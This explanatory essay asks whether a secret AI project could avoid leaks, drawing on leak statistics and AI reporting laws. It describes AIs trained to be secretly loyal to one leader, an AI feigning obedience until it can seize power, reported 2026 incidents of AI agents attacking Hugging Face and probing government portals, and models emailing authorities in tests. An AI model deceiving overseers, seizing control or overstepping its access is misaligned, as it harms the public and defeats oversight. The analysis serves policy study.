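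Whatever the true value of p, a project is less likely to be exposed if fewer people know about it, and AI could do jobs that would otherwise require more insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes this argument about seizing a state. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order or warn somebody, but a workforce of AIs could be loyal to one person. In one hypothetical scenario in the paper, a chief executive replaces his researchers with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs later ones in the same way, until the army is using AI systems whose real loyalty only he knows, which would make N equal to 1 in Grimes's formula.

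In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects AGI to let companies do secret research with fewer people than projects like Dragonfly and Maven needed. Dragonfly was Google's project to develop a censored search engine for China, and Maven was its work analysing drone footage for the American military. The press found out about both in 2018, and many employees protested.

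AI workers are also easier to watch than people. An employer can record everything an AI reads and writes, question it as often as it likes and erase its memory afterwards, but it can't monitor an engineer's private life. The Omegas already erase the memory of their MTurk programs. The employer could also use AI to search the remaining employees' messages for signs that someone was about to talk, and to give each employee only the information they needed. These measures would lower p as well as N.

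With the higher value of p, reducing the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 cuts the ten-year risk of exposure from 89% to 11%. But the risk falls that far only if the other 950 never knew the secret. People who lose their jobs to an AI still remember what they learned, and they have a grievance. In the CIA's case, a fundraiser who had lost his job took the memo to *Ramparts*. AI staff would therefore help more in a project that used them from the start than in a large company that tried to become secretive later.

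Fewer employees also wouldn't make the project's chip orders, power supply or payments any less visible.

### Founders who quarrel and AIs that talk

Grimes's formula gives every insider the same chance of talking, but in a small group one unhappy person can be more likely to talk than all the others combined. Suppose 49 insiders each have Grimes's chance of 4.09 in a million a year, while a co-founder who has fallen out with the rest has a 5% chance a year. The risk of a leak within ten years is then about 40%, compared with 0.2% if the co-founder had the same chance as the others. A co-founder is also likely to have documents and to be believed.

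Founders of AI companies often quarrel. A group of senior OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, and took him back within days. Elon Musk, another co-founder, later sued the company, and court filings made some of the founders' old emails public. A secret project could replace its junior programmers with AI, but replacing a founder would create an enemy who knows the secret.

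An AI might also reveal the secret. Kokotajlo writes that the leaders of a secret project would have to decide whether to train their AIs always to obey, or to defy them and alert the public or the government if the leaders seemed corrupt. Some models have already done something similar in tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes email journalists and the police when it had the necessary tools, instructions to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing. Forethought wants developers to train their models to refuse any request to insert secret loyalties.

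A leader who planned to seize power would try to train this behaviour out, and could test whether the training had worked. But if it failed, it would probably fail in many copies at once, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to react to the same order in much the same way. A thousand human insiders would vary more, since they have different consciences and quarrels. Grimes's assumption of independent leaks therefore does not suit the copies well, and the project would depend on having judged that one model correctly.

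An AI that never reveals the secret could be even worse for the leader. Forethought warns that it may only be pretending to serve him until it can take power itself.

### Who has to be told

Some governments now seek information about AI models that a company uses only internally. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

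All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also use the reporting portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

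The reports are confidential. According to the National Law Review, the state will start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents by January 2027, so Californians may learn that an incident happened but not at which company.

Front companies wouldn't help a project stay below the revenue limit, because the law combines the revenue of all companies under common control, even if that control runs through intermediaries. But only revenue from the previous calendar year counts. If the Omegas' film company opened in January, it could earn billions of dollars before the group counted as a large developer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the company earns in 15 minutes three months after opening.

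The law wouldn't apply to the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, because a gaming card that performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second would need over 30,000 years to reach the threshold. Even for the models it covers, the law defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The AI must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A project that used its AI to buy news channels and win elections would have no such incident to report.

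New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks before putting it on the market, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

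The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only for research might be exempt. The Omegas probably wouldn't be, because they sell European viewers films that Prometheus made. But an official could raise this objection only if they knew Prometheus existed.

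These reporting rules all depend on the developer telling the truth, so it is important to protect employees who contradict it. The Californian law forbids developers to punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their response to each report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection does not cover contractors, which Snowden was, or disclosures to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

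The attorney general could be especially useful if, as Kokotajlo expects, the company had already told the president the secret, because a report to a federal authority might then reach someone who was in on it. But an Omega who reported the plan would risk more than losing a job, and employment law offers little protection against those other risks.

### What came out in 2026, and when

The fastest of three disclosures in 2026 came from a victim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed reports on 26 August. OpenAI's employees couldn't have kept the attack secret by staying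 silent, because Hugging Face had already made it public.

Another case took much longer to become public. In June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, part of the American public health insurance system, but the public learned of it only in September. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed government sites, the Associated Press reported. Three months is a modest delay for an ordinary company, but the Omegas' revenue would grow about 32-fold in that time at the film company's pace. A quarterly summary to California could arrive after a similar delay.

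The third disclosure was about a model that the public couldn't use. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Mills also found more than two dozen people willing to talk about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models.

That number makes Grimes's lower estimate look far too small for today's AI companies. Even if 20,000 people had known about those debates, a chance of 4.09 in a million would mean about one leak every 12 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Grimes, because he counts only leaks that end a secret, whereas Mills's sources left out many details. The Omegas would also choose their colleagues more carefully than a company with thousands of employees can. But many of Mills's sources were worried about safety, and a small team that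 believed its AI might escape would have at least as much reason to worry.
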